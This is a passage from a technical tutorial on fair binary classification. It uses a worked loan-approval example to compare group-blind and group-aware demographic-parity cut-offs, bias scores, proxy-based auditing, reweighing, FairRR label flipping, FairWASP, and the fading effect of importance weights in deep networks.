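|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | −1.875 | 0.44 |
| 0 | −5 | 0.34 |

The cut-off is linear in q(x), with slope t/(2p₀p₁), which is 0.2 here. If the lender's estimate of q(x) is wrong by 0.1, the cut-off for that person moves by 0.02. The slope is proportional to t, so the same error moves the cut-off further when t is larger.

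### Why t needs its own search

The value t = 0.064 gives exact parity only if the lender knows each applicant's group. For the group-blind rule, Zeng and colleagues define a separate disparity function and use it to find the t closest to zero that keeps disparity within the tolerance. The two values of t can differ greatly.

Suppose that the lender sees each applicant's repayment probability and home district, and that group membership would not help predict repayment any further. The North has 80% of the applicants, and 95% of its applicants belong to group 1. The South has the other 20%, and 80% of its applicants belong to group 0. Within each group, repayment probabilities have the same distribution in both districts. The two groups overlap at probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, where q(x) is 0.95 in the North and 0.2 in the South. Outside that range, an applicant's group can be determined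 from the probability, but none of those applicants is near a cut-off.

| | Unconstrained | t = 0.064 | t found by a new search, 0.114 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off in the North | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.553 |
| Cut-off in the South | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.287 |
| Disparity | 0.25 | 0.109 | 0 |
| Added error, in percentage points | 0 | 0.45 | 1.42 |

The old value of t leaves more than two-fifths of the disparity. A lower cut-off in the South lets in some members of group 1 as well as group 0, and a higher one in the North turns away some members of group 0, so each change partly offsets its own effect on the disparity. The lender has to move the cut-offs further apart, and parity adds 1.42 points to the error rate, compared with 0.8 points when the lender knows the group. A group-blind rule cannot have a lower error rate than the best group-aware rule at the same tolerance, because a lender that knows the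 group can ignore it.

When the features reveal little about group membership, the best rule can be absurd. Suppose the lender no longer sees the district, only the repayment probability. At every probability between 0.2 and 0.8 there are four applicants from group 1 for each one from group 0, so q(x) equals p₁, the weight is zero, and no value of t changes any decision in that range. The disparity depends only on decisions about applicants above 0.8, who all belong to group 1, and those below 0.2, who all belong to group 0. The most accurate group-blind rule under exact parity has t = 0.2. It approves applicants above 0.5, rejects those between 0.2 and 0.5, and approves those below 0.2. The extra loans go to the people least likely to repay, and the error rate rises by four points.

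The earlier limit on t also no longer holds. With known groups, t for exact parity is at most the smaller group's share, which is 0.2 here. If every applicant's q(x) were between 0.75 and 0.85, every weight would be between −0.3125 and 0.3125, and the lender would need a t of at least 3.2 to reverse a decision it was certain about. The search for t therefore has to start from a wider interval.

### The bias score

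The same rule can also be written as a correction to decisions that the lender has already made. Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, start from the unconstrained classifier, which approves everybody above 1/2, and ask which of its decisions to reverse. Each reversal adds |2η(x) − 1| expected errors. It also changes the disparity, by −w(x) if the applicant had been approved and by +w(x) if the applicant had been rejected. Dividing the reduction in disparity by the added errors gives

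b(x) = w(x)/(2η(x) − 1),

which they call the bias score. (Theirs has the opposite sign, because they subtract group 1's rate from group 0's.) When the unconstrained rule favours group 1, the lender reverses every decision whose score is above 1/t. Some algebra turns this condition back into the cut-off 1/2 + (t/2)·w(x).

In the two-district example, 1/t is about 8.8.

| Applicant | Repayment probability | Unconstrained decision | Bias score | Final decision |
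|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.52 | Approve | 23.4 | Reject |
| North | 0.60 | Approve | 4.7 | Approve |
| South | 0.60 | Approve | −18.8 | Approve |
| South | 0.40 | Reject | 18.8 | Approve |
| South | 0.25 | Reject | 7.5 | Reject |

Reversing a decision with a negative score would add errors and widen the disparity, so the lender never does it. The remaining reversals all add errors and reduce the disparity, which is why ranking them works even though ranking approvals did not. The lender starts with the highest score and works down the list until the disparity is within the tolerance.

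The score depends on uncertainty as well as likely group membership. Chen and colleagues give the example of university admissions, where it is fairer to admit a strong student than a borderline one if both are equally likely to come from the favoured group. The decision on the borderline student has the higher score, so it changes first.

The scores do not depend on t, so a lender can compute them once and then try any tolerance. With a single constraint, a decision reversed at a loose tolerance stays reversed at a tighter one, but this can fail when there are more constraints. Equalised odds requires equal selection rates among people with positive outcomes and also among people with negative ones. It therefore gives each person two scores, and the rule reverses a decision when a weighted sum of the two is large enough. On artificial data, Chen and colleagues found that tightening the permitted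 gap from 0.15 to 0.01 restored some decisions that the looser limit had reversed. They conclude that no single number can measure how biased a decision is in this case. A lender that wants parity by both race and sex also has two scores per person, one for each requirement.

Chen and colleagues tested the method for parity on two standard data sets, using one neural network to predict the outcome and another to predict the group. On US census records, they predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with men and women as the groups. The disparity among new people was below or close to the tolerance. On COMPAS, a much smaller file of criminal defendants, they predicted reoffending, with racial groups, and the disparity exceeded the tolerance by a fairly wide margin. An older correction that needs each defendant's race at the time of decision did better there. Chen and colleagues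 attribute the excess disparity to the size of the file, which left about 3,200 people for training and 1,056 for choosing the threshold. A group-blind rule has to estimate q(x) as well as η(x), which adds a source of error that a method using the actual group avoids.

### Winners and losers in the same group

A lender that knows the group sets one cut-off per group, so it never changes the order of applicants within a group, but a group-blind lender does. In the two-district example, a group 0 applicant from the North with a repayment probability of 0.55 loses a loan, while a group 0 applicant from the South with a probability of 0.3 gains one. Among 10,000 applicants, 533 people in the North lose loans under parity, including 27 from group 0, the group parity is supposed to help. Another 533 people in the South gain loans, including 107 from group 1.

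In *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, Divol and Gaucher (2024) show that this is the usual result. They call a classifier envy-free within groups if the fairness correction never withdraws approval from one member of a group while granting it to another member of the same group. They prove that the best group-blind rule under parity is not envy-free unless the correction only adds approvals or only withdraws them.

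When the unconstrained rule favours group 1, the correction newly rejects only people with positive weight and newly approves only people with negative weight. The theorem assumes that the features never determine anyone's group with certainty, so some members of each group lose a place and others gain one.

Being envy-free in this sense is a weak condition. The lender that sees only repayment probabilities reaches parity by adding approvals, so nobody loses a loan and its rule is envy-free. Yet it rejects members of group 0 whose repayment probability is 0.45 and approves members whose probability is 0.05. A stricter condition, which Divol and Gaucher call order preservation, requires the correction to keep the order of people within each group. They study it for regression, which predicts a number, such as a salary, and where parity requires the predictions to have the same distribution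 in both groups. Under the same assumption about the features, they prove that no group-blind prediction can satisfy parity and preserve order unless the unconstrained prediction already satisfies parity.

When a lender comes to regard defaults as more costly, the best group-blind rule approves a smaller share of applicants but, oddly, can also approve someone it rejected under the looser standard. Divol and Gaucher construct cases in which this happens.

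Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley drew attention to such effects in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2018). According to Divol and Gaucher, their simulations showed that group-blind methods often give up more accuracy than necessary for a given disparity, and can discriminate within a group. They suspected that these methods work by estimating the group from the other features, which may have no bearing on the outcome. Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen proved in 2023 that the best group-blind classifier does estimate the group this way, and this can be seen in the weight w(x). In the two-district example, the district does not help predict repayment once the lender knows an applicant's probability, but two applicants with a probability of 0.4 get different decisions because one lives in the North and the other in the South. Divol and Gaucher therefore describe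 the rule as an indirect form of unequal treatment by group.

### When the side effects are worth accepting

The group-blind rule has the clear advantage that two people with the same features always get the same decision, whatever their group. Separate cut-offs cannot guarantee this. Anyone who thinks a decision-maker should never look at a person's group has a reason to accept envy within groups rather than use openly different cut-offs.

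The stronger argument is that a lender that can't use group membership must either leave the disparity at 0.25 or correct it without that information, and this rule adds the fewest errors of any such correction. The envy may also affect few people. In the two-district example, 427 members of group 0 gain loans and 27 lose them. The better the features reveal the group, the closer the rule comes to the group-aware one, and the fewer people lose out in this way.

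These arguments do not support a lender that could lawfully use group membership but chooses not to for appearances. Such a lender loses nearly twice as much accuracy, changes the order of applicants within each group, and still treats people according to their probable group. The arguments also fail when the features say little about the group, as for the lender that sees only repayment probabilities. Exact parity then requires lending to people who will almost certainly default, and it is more sensible to set a looser tolerance or look for more informative features.

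### Why a guessed group cannot replace the real one

Guessing each applicant's group and then applying the group-aware cut-offs does not generally give exact parity. In the two-district example, suppose the lender treats everyone in the North as group 1, with a cut-off of 0.54, and everyone in the South as group 0, with a cut-off of 0.34. The guess is right for 92% of applicants, but the approval rates are 58.75% for group 1 and 52.5% for group 0, so a quarter of the original disparity remains.

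In this example the lender could close the gap by raising t, because q(x) takes only two values among the applicants near the cut-offs. Usually q(x) varies from person to person. A guessed label gives someone with a 55% chance of belonging to group 1 the same cut-off as someone with a 95% chance, and raising t moves that cut-off equally for both. The weight function gives them different cut-offs. The lender also needs data with true group labels to discover that a gap remains.

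Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) prove in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* that the shortcut does not always work. Their result is for regression, which predicts numbers rather than approvals. They assign each person to the more likely group and give a counterexample to each of two ways of using that guess.

In the first, the designer makes the predictions independent of the guessed group in the hope that they will then be independent of the real one. This can fail. For example, two groups of equal size, A and B, might have a feature x that equals the outcome. In group A, x is between 0 and 0.5 for 80% of people and between 0.75 and 1 for the rest. In group B, it is between 0.5 and 0.75 for 60% and between 0.75 and 1 for the rest. Within each range, x is spread evenly. The best guess assigns everyone with x up to 0.5 to A and everyone else to B. The best prediction that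 is independent of the guessed group adds 0.3 to x for people guessed to be in A and subtracts 0.2 for people guessed to be in B, which spreads the predictions of both guessed groups evenly from 0.3 to 0.8. But 40% of the people who are really in A have predictions between 0.3 and 0.55, compared with 60% of those really in B.

In the second way, the designer takes the best group-aware prediction and gives it the guessed group instead of the real one. For example, x is again the outcome, spread evenly from 0 to 1 in the first group and from 0.5 to 1 in the second. With the real groups, the best fair prediction is 0.75x + 0.25 for the first group and 1.5x − 0.5 for the second. Both formulas spread the predictions evenly from 0.25 to 1, so a cut-off at 0.625 would select half of each group. But the designer guesses that everyone with x above 0.5 is in the second group, which is twice as dense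 there. Members of the first group with x above 0.5 now get the second group's formula, under which they need an x of at least 0.75 to reach 0.625. The same cut-off therefore selects 25% of the first group and 50% of the second.

The failure in the second example extends to classifiers, because a cut-off on a prediction is a classifier. The example's distributions are artificial, so it does not establish how large the failure is in practice. Generali Lince and colleagues also tried the shortcut on real data, again for regression. They predicted first-year grades for 20,649 American law students and violent crime rates for 1,994 American communities, using a white and a non-white group in both cases. Guessing the group gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and parity than their own method, which uses the group probabilities directly. On the crime data, guessing was also worse throughout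 than FairReg, an earlier group-blind method.

A guessed group label can still be useful as a feature. Generali Lince and colleagues point out that a designer can add it to x and recompute the probability of group membership given both. The resulting rule is the group-blind one if the label adds no information about group membership to the other features, and the group-aware one if the label is always right. Between these extremes, the weight function sets the label's influence according to how much information it adds.

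### Measuring disparity with a proxy

An auditor who wants to measure a lender's disparity without a record of the applicants' groups faces the same difficulty. The usual remedy is a proxy, an observable feature related to the group, such as the district. In the two-district example, the unconstrained lender approves 61.25% of applicants in the North and 42.5% in the South. An auditor who treats the districts as the groups would report a disparity of 0.19, but the true disparity is 0.25.

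Weighting by probability may not improve the estimate. If the auditor counts each approval in the North as 95% of an approval for group 1 and 5% of one for group 0, and each approval in the South as 20% and 80%, the estimated disparity falls to 0.14. This calculation assumes that both groups have the same approval rate within each district, but the lender approves 62.5% of group 1 and 37.5% of group 0 in both districts.

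The identity D = average of f(x)·w(x) is exact when q(x) is based on every feature the classifier uses. The error arises because the auditor's probabilities are based on the district alone, while the lender also uses the repayment probability, which is related to the group. An auditor with all the lender's features and correct values of q(x) would find 0.25 without knowing anyone's group.

The district totals alone do not determine the disparity. The North has 8,000 applicants, 400 of them in group 0, and the lender approves 4,900. The South has 2,000 applicants, 400 of them in group 1, and the lender approves 850. If the lender approved everybody from group 0 in the North and nobody from group 1 in the South, the disparity would be −0.06, in favour of group 0. If it approved nobody from group 0 in the North and everybody from group 1 in the South, the disparity would be 0.44. Both extremes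 fit the auditor's figures, so the auditor can't even tell which group the lender favours.

Generali Lince and colleagues credit Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2022) with impossibility results about assessing fairness when the protected group is unobserved. Most of the other researchers they review try to show, by assumptions about the proxy or by experiment, that a small disparity between the predicted groups implies a small one between the real groups. Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2023), for example, study how to estimate and control equalised odds with a predicted group. Generali Lince and colleagues think the assumptions in such studies are often too strong to hold in practice, and cite the disparity that remained in their own trials of the guessed label.

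The two-district example supports their caution. If the lender chose cut-offs that made approval rates equal in the North and the South, an audit by district would show perfect parity, but the true disparity would still be 0.109. The lender can discover this only from a sample of applicants whose real group it knows. That sample can be much smaller than the full set of applications, and the lender can keep it separate from the decision system.

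## Turning the thresholds into training weights

A lender can apply its cut-offs after estimating each applicant's outcome probability, or it can build them into training by counting errors on some past applicants more heavily than errors on others. The fitted classifier then makes the fair decisions with an ordinary cut-off of 1/2. Weighting suits a lender whose software returns decisions rather than probabilities. It also produces the group-blind rule without a separate model to predict group membership.

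### A cut-off as a pair of weights

Training chooses the classifier with the smallest total error on past cases. Suppose the lender gives weight 1 − T to every past applicant who repaid and weight T to every one who defaulted. For applicants with outcome probability η, rejection then has an expected weighted error of (1 − T)η, and approval has one of T(1 − η). Approval has the smaller error when

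(1 − T)η > T(1 − η), which simplifies to η > T.

Each cut-off therefore corresponds to a pair of weights, and equal weights give a cut-off of 1/2. Under exact parity, the loan example has the following weights.

| | Cut-off | Weight on repayers | Weight on defaulters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Group 0 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.34 |

Only the ratio of the two weights affects a group's cut-off. In group 0, rejecting a future repayer counts 1.94 times as much as approving a future defaulter, and in group 1 it counts 0.85 times as much.

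Most software doesn't minimise the number of errors, because that number changes in jumps and is hard to optimise. It minimises a smooth substitute, often the log loss, for which the best score is the outcome probability itself. With weights, the best score becomes

(1 − T)η / [(1 − T)η + T(1 − η)],

which is above 1/2 exactly when η is above T. These scores are no longer calibrated. Two applicants who each have a 0.5 chance of repaying get a score of 0.46 if they belong to group 1 and 0.66 if they belong to group 0. A lender that also uses the score to set interest rates must first undo the weighting, by multiplying the score's odds by T/(1 − T).

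In logistic regression, where the log-odds are linear in the features, the training weights add −0.16 to the log-odds for group 1 and 0.66 for group 0. If the model has a separate intercept for each group and its formula is correct, weighting changes only the intercepts, so it makes the same decisions as moving the cut-offs afterwards. If the formula is wrong, as when a straight line stands in for a curve, weighting also changes the slopes and tends to improve the fit around each group's cut-off, which is a reason to prefer weights with a simple model. But the lender has to refit the model for every value of t it tries, whereas it can try new cut-offs on the same scores without refitting.

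### Weighting the errors or resampling the file

Zeng and colleagues prove that both obvious ways to use such weights lead to the best fair classifier. Their theorem on cost-sensitive training concerns the total weighted error, with weights 1 − Tₐ and Tₐ in each group. For any t between zero and the value that gives exact parity, the classifier that minimises this error is the most accurate among classifiers with the same disparity or less. The lender can therefore trace the whole trade-off between accuracy and disparity by varying t, without imposing a constraint during training.

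In the theorem on resampling, the weights apply to the data instead of the errors. The lender divides past applicants into four cells by group and recorded outcome, then multiplies each cell's share of the file by its weight. The mix of features within each cell must stay the same. An ordinary classifier fitted to the new file with no fairness requirement is then the best fair classifier for the original population. This follows from Bayes' rule. If the lender multiplies the number of repayers by 1 − T and the number of defaulters by T, the share of repayers among applicants with given features becomes the weighted score above.

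| Cell | Original file | Weight | Resampled file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, repaid | 4,800 | 0.46 | 4,532 |
| Group 1, defaulted | 3,200 | 0.54 | 3,547 |
| Group 0, repaid | 800 | 0.66 | 1,084 |
| Group 0, defaulted | 1,200 | 0.34 | 837 |

In the new file, 56.1% of group 1 and 56.4% of group 0 repay, compared with 60% and 40% in the original. The new rates are nearly equal, but the theorem does not require them to be.

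Resampling works with software that does not accept weights, but randomly copying and discarding cases adds noise, and discarding them also loses real data. The 2024 preprint by Zeng and colleagues omits the same 2 when it estimates the cut-offs for resampling. The error does not change these cut-offs, because the search for t finds half the correct value, which compensates for the missing 2.

### When a group's total weight matters

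The resampling theorem lets the lender multiply all of one group's weights by a constant. If the model treats the groups separately, the constant has no effect, because it scales every option for that group equally. It matters when the groups share parameters, such as a single slope or cut-off, because the group with more total weight then has more influence on them.

A short calculation shows which constant to choose. If f is the probability of approving an applicant, the expected weighted error on that applicant is

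(1 − Tₐ)η + f · (Tₐ − η).

Since 2Tₐ = 1 + t·w, twice the second term is f · (1 − 2η + t·w), which is the quantity the lender minimised when it paid a price t on disparity. Averaging over all applicants gives

weighted error = ½ · [R(f) + t · D(f)] + constant.

This holds for every classifier, including poor ones. Within any restricted family, such as linear rules, the classifier with the lowest weighted error is therefore the most accurate member with that much disparity or less. The equation requires the two weights to add up to the same total in both groups. (With a smooth loss, it holds only approximately in a restricted family.)

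If the lender must use one cut-off for everybody, the weights 0.46, 0.54, 0.66 and 0.34 lead to a cut-off of 0.8 × 0.54 + 0.2 × 0.34 = 0.5, because four in five applicants with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 belong to group 1. If the lender multiplies group 0's weights by four to make up for its smaller size, the groups count equally and the cut-off falls to 0.44. This raises the error rate by 0.45 percentage points but leaves the disparity at 0.25, which is the same for any common cut-off between 0.2 and 0.8.

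The same reasoning gives the group-blind rule. If the model sees only the features x, the weights of the two groups mix according to the probability q(x) of belonging to group 1, and the cut-off for a person with those features becomes

q(x)·T₁ + (1 − q(x))·T₀.

This is the cut-off 1/2 + (t/2)·w(x) in another form. In the two-district example, where t is 0.114, the lender trains with T₁ = 0.571 and T₀ = 0.216. The mixture is 0.553 in the North, where 95% of the borderline applicants belong to group 1, and 0.287 in the South, the same values as before. Training this way needs only the recorded group of each past applicant, not an estimate of q(x). Yang and colleagues find that cut-offs for several sensitive features at once also depend on a weighted sum of group probabilities, and they base a training method on this result.

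### Reweighing by cell counts

The best-known weights are older and need no search. AIF360, an open-source toolkit for fair machine learning, includes a method called reweighing, which it credits to a 2012 paper by Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders. Each person in group a with recorded outcome y gets the weight

W(a, y) = P(a) · P(y) / P(a, y),

where P(a, y) is the cell's share of the population. The numerator is the share the cell would have if the outcome were independent of the group. In the loan example, 56% of all applicants repay, so a repayer in group 0 gets 0.2 × 0.56 / 0.08 = 1.4. A defaulter in group 0 gets 0.733, a repayer in group 1 gets 0.933 and a defaulter in group 1 gets 1.1. In the weighted file each group keeps its size, and 56% of each group repays.

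To find the cut-off that these weights imply, compare the two weighted errors as before. The classifier approves when W(a, 1)·η > W(a, 0)·(1 − η), or

η/(1 − η) > W(a, 0)/W(a, 1).

P(a) cancels from the right-hand side, which leaves

[P(a, 1)/P(a, 0)] / [P(Y = 1)/P(Y = 0)].

Each group's cut-off odds are therefore its outcome odds divided by the overall odds. The overall odds of repayment are 0.56/0.44 = 1.273. Group 1's odds are 1.5, so its cut-off has odds of 1.179, a probability of 0.541. Group 0's odds are 0.667, so its cut-off has odds of 0.524, a probability of 0.344.

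These are very close to the best cut-offs of 0.54 and 0.34, and the remaining disparity is only 0.0035. The closeness is partly luck. Suppose group 0's repayment probabilities were spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.5 instead of from 0 to 0.8. The group's average repayment rate would still be 40%, so all four cells would keep their shares and reweighing would give the same weights.

| | Group 0 from 0 to 0.8: reweighing | Group 0 from 0 to 0.8: best rule | Group 0 from 0.3 to 0.5: reweighing | Group 0 from 0.3 to 0.5: best rule |
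|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off for group 1 | 0.541 | 0.540 | 0.541 | 0.529 |
| Cut-off for group 0 | 0.344 | 0.340 | 0.344 | 0.382 |
| Group 1 approved | 57.4% | 57.5% | 57.4% | 58.8% |
| Group 0 approved | 57.0% | 57.5% | 78.1% | 58.8% |
| Disparity | 0.0035 | 0 | −0.21 | 0 |
| Added error, in percentage points | 0.78 | 0.80 | 2.61 | 1.47 |

When group 0 is bunched, the unconstrained lender approves none of its members, and lowering the cut-off slightly admits many of them. Reweighing lowers the cut-off too far, which leaves a disparity of 0.21 in favour of group 0 and adds nearly twice as much error as exact parity requires.

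No formula based on the cell counts could avoid this. The two versions of the example have identical cells, so any such formula must give them identical weights, but the best weights for group 0 are 0.66 and 0.34 in the original version and 0.618 and 0.382 in the bunched one. The best weights depend on how many people have probabilities near the cut-offs, which can't be determined from the counts. Balancing the training outcomes is the wrong target here as well, because the best weights for the bunched version give repayment rates of 57.1% for group 1 and 51.9% for group 0 in the weighted file.

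Reweighing does better when half of the population has the positive outcome. The overall odds are then 1, so each group's cut-off is its own rate of positive outcomes. The average of the cut-offs, weighted by the groups' shares of the population, is 1/2, as the best rule requires. Reweighing is then the most accurate rule at the disparity it reaches, provided that it has not overshot parity. It still doesn't let the lender choose that disparity. Its weights are a sensible place to start, but the lender should measure the classifier's selection rates before relying on them.

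### Weights that assume the records are biased

The weights so far take the recorded outcomes as given and give up some accuracy to reach parity. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, instead assume that the true outcomes satisfy parity and that somebody recorded them with a bias while trying to be accurate. The recorded probabilities are then as close as possible to the true ones, given the amount of bias. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

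From this assumption, Jiang and Nachum prove that the bias multiplies the odds of a positive outcome by the same factor for everyone in a group. Weighting the training cases can reverse this bias without changing any labels. For demographic parity, the log-odds are too low by λ(1/p₀ − 1) in group 0 and too high by λ in group 1, where λ is an unknown number. The weights on positive and negative cases again add to 1. To find λ, the designer trains a classifier, compares group 0's selection rate with the overall rate, adjusts λ, recalculates the weights and trains again.

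In the loan example, this search ends with cut-offs of 0.541 and 0.341, or 0.530 and 0.382 when group 0 is bunched between 0.3 and 0.5. Both pairs almost match the best rule, although Jiang and Nachum derive them from a different premise. Their formula makes the groups' shifts in log-odds, weighted by the groups' shares, add up to zero, while the best rule does the same for shifts in probability. Log-odds are close to a straight-line function of probability near 1/2, so the two conditions nearly agree there. The different premise does change how to interpret the result. If the records are biased as Jiang and Nachum assume, the 0.8 points of added error count as errors only against the faulty records, and the new classifier is closer to the truth.

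Jiang and Nachum's theorem has a drawback shared by most weighting schemes. Training on the weighted, biased outcomes is equivalent to training on the true ones, but with a different mix of people. With weights of 0.66 and 0.34, a group 0 applicant with a repayment probability of 0.8 has an average weight of 0.596, while one with no chance of repaying has 0.34. This does not affect a flexible model, and Jiang and Nachum show that under mild conditions it does not affect the bias of the final classifier. But a rigid model fits the heavily weighted people better than the others.

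The assumption about how the bias arises is easy to violate. It fails when the debt collectors record a third of group 0's repayers as defaulters. A true repayment probability of 0.9 then becomes 0.6 in the records, which divides the odds by 6. A true probability of 0.3 becomes 0.2, which divides the odds by only 1.7, so no single factor can reverse both changes.

*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) studies this kind of labelling bias, in which some positives from one group are recorded as negatives. It increases the weight of that group's recorded positives until their weighted share matches the share in the other group, and under certain conditions this recovers the best classifier for the true outcomes. If 60% of each group truly repays but the records show 40% for group 0, the required factor is 2.25, which implies a cut-off of 0.308 on the recorded probability. The correct cut-off is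 1/3, because a true probability of 1/2 appears as 1/3 in the records. The method would therefore wrongly approve people whose recorded probability is between 0.308 and 1/3. In the same model, an equal opportunity constraint during training recovers the best classifier, but a demographic parity constraint is inadequate.

### Changing the data as little as possible

Xiong, Dalmasso and colleagues (2024) object in *FairWASP* that earlier weighting methods give no guarantee about how far they distort the data. A model trained on a badly distorted file may learn the wrong relation between features and outcomes. Their method chooses a weight for each person rather than for each cell. It picks the weights that minimise the Wasserstein distance to the original file, the total distance the data have to move, while keeping every group's share of positive outcomes close to the overall share. When the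 method deletes a defaulter, for example, the replacement that moves the data least is a second copy of a repayer with nearly the same features.

Xiong and colleagues prove that whole-number weights do as well as fractional ones, so the weights can be applied by deleting some rows and duplicating others, and any software can use the new file. To make repayers 56% of each group in the data without changing the groups' sizes, a lender with 10,000 past applicants would delete 320 defaulters and duplicate 320 repayers in group 0, then delete 320 repayers and duplicate 320 defaulters in group 1.

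FairWASP chooses weights that keep the reweighted data close to the original, rather than weights that maximise the classifier's accuracy. Xiong and colleagues argue that the two goals go together, because a small Wasserstein distance limits how much the average of any gradually changing function can differ between the two datasets. But an approval decision jumps from 0 to 1 at the cut-off, so this limit doesn't apply to it. As in reweighing, the parity condition applies to the recorded outcomes, so it does not guarantee equal selection rates.

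A lender can instead alter the labels at random. *FairRR* (Zeng, Ward and Cheng, 2024) adapts randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 to protect people who answer sensitive survey questions. In Warner's method, each respondent gives the opposite of their true answer with a known probability. In FairRR, the lender flips some of group 1's positive labels to negative and some of group 0's negative labels to positive. The flipping probabilities are the smallest that make an ordinary classifier fitted to the new labels equal to the best fair classifier for the original ones.

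When the unconstrained rule favours group 1, a positive label in group 1 stays positive with probability 1/(1 + t/p₁), and a negative label in group 0 stays negative with probability 1/(1 + t/p₀). With t = 0.064, the lender flips the labels of 7.4% of group 1's repayers and 24.2% of group 0's defaulters, or about 647 labels in a file of 10,000. After the flips, a group 1 applicant has a positive label with probability 0.926η, which is above 1/2 when η is above 0.54. For a group 0 applicant, the probability is η + 0.242(1 − η), which is above 1/2 when η is above 0.34.

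With unlimited data, FairRR and the weights of 0.46, 0.54, 0.66 and 0.34 lead to the same decisions. FairRR works with software that doesn't support weights, but unlike weighting, it puts several hundred false records into the lender's training file. Jiang and Nachum warn that the law may treat this as training on falsified data, and Xiong and colleagues make a similar point about customer and patient records.

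### Weights that follow the predictions

Reweighing fell short because it used only recorded outcomes. *Boosting Fair Classifier Generalization through Adaptive Priority Reweighing* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same ratio of expected to observed shares, but calculates it from the classifier's current decisions. The unconstrained lender approves 57.5% of all applicants and 37.5% of group 0, so group 0's repayers start with a weight of 0.575/0.375 = 1.53. The lender then retrains and recalculates the weights until its decisions are independent of the group. The weights therefore depend on how many people are near the cut-offs. If the classifier approves nobody in a group, as with the bunched version of group 0, the formula divides by zero, and a program would need some other way to start.

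Within each cell, Hu and colleagues also give more weight to people whose scores are near the decision boundary. They argue that equal weights within a cell leave many training cases close to the boundary, where a slight difference between the training data and new data reverses decisions and brings the disparity back. The extra weight is meant to maintain parity when the classifier is applied to new people.

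### Why weights can fade in large networks

Weights affect a classifier only if it has to make mistakes, because they determine which mistakes it makes. A large neural network may have enough parameters to classify every training case correctly. The lender's network would then make the same decisions on the training file as the unconstrained all-knowing lender. Its disparity there would be 0.20 at every value of t, so a search for t on that file would never end.

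Byrd and Lipton (2018) show in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that the effect of weights can fade as a network trains. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 images of each, and weighted one kind of animal up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear relation to how many images were called dogs. Across 17 different weightings, an average of 82% of the networks agreed on the label of a test image. Networks trained with the same weighting but different random starting points agreed slightly less, at 78%. The effect also faded in a language model that judged whether two sentences had the same meaning.

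The explanation comes from earlier theory on simpler, linear models. When a line can separate the two classes, the training loss has no minimum, because the model can always reduce it by making its scores more extreme. Training therefore keeps enlarging the scores, and the boundary moves towards the one that leaves the widest gap on either side. That boundary depends only on where the nearest cases are, not on their training weights.

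Weights move the boundary less as the score gets steeper, as a case with one repayer and one defaulter shows. For a given steepness, the loss is smallest when the boundary is off-centre by ln(r)/(2M) of the gap between the two people, where r is the ratio of their weights and M is the difference between their scores. With group 0's ratio of 1.94, the boundary is off-centre by 8% of the gap when M is 4 and by 0.8% when M is 40. Even a ratio of 256 moves it only 7% off-centre when M is 40.

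L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, stops the scores from growing without limit, and Byrd and Lipton found that it restored part of the effect. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. They were dissatisfied with L2 as a remedy because the size of the fairness correction then depends on a setting unrelated to fairness. A lender can compensate by searching for t while measuring disparity on separate data, but the resulting weights no longer correspond to the cut-offs in the formula.

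Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained the fading formally, using the kinds of solution that gradient descent tends to reach, and extended the explanation to weights that the model learns during training. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the main experiments and found that the effect again faded with longer training. L2 regularisation preserved the effect, but dropout did not. Weights remained effective in traditional models when the classes overlapped.

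Lending data often belong to that last category. If a scorecard uses a dozen features and many applicants look alike, some will repay and others will not, and no model with those features can separate them. The weights then work as the theorems predict. They are more likely to fail with a large network that has hundreds of features per applicant, because it may be able to memorise the training data.

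Duplicating rows does not help such a network, because the copy of a case is in the same place as the original. Deleting rows can move the boundary, which is why Byrd and Lipton contrast it with weighting. Relabelling also still works, in a sense, when the network memorises its labels. A network that reproduced every label after the FairRR flips would approve 55.6% of group 1 and 54.5% of group 0 in the training file, but it would also have memorised the 647 false labels. A lender with such a network may do better to leave training unchanged and apply separate cut-offs to scores calibrated on people outside the training file.

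## Estimating the rule from data, step by step

The cut-offs of 0.54 and 0.34 assume that the lender knows every applicant's repayment probability. A real lender must estimate the probabilities, the group shares and the adjustment t from records of past applicants. Putting these estimates into the formula gives a plug-in estimate of the best rule, and Zeng and colleagues call their version the fair plug-in rule. It is a post-processing method, because the lender first trains an ordinary model and then corrects the disparity by moving the cut-offs.

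### Splitting the file

A lender with 10,000 past applicants might fit the model on 5,000 of them, calibrate its scores on 1,500, search for t on another 1,500 and measure the result on the last 2,000. The lender keeps these sets separate because a flexible model fits its training cases better than new ones. Its scores for the training cases are too close to 0 and 1, most of all when the model is a network that has memorised them. Too few of those cases therefore appear to be near the cut-offs, and the t that closes the gap among them is wrong for new applicants.

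The lender should draw each part at random within each of the four cells, so that every part has the same mix of groups and outcomes. Even then, group 0 supplies only 300 of the 1,500 people in the search, and the lender must estimate that group's selection rate from those 300 alone.

In 2019, Chzhen, Denis and colleagues developed a two-step method of this kind for equal opportunity in *Leveraging Labeled and Unlabeled Data for Consistent Fair Binary Classification*. In their experiments they used the same people for both steps, because splitting their small data sets would have weakened the model. Their theory does not cover this reuse, but they offer the intuition that the first step estimates how outcomes depend on the features, while the second estimates how the features are distributed, and these are separate parts of the population's distribution.

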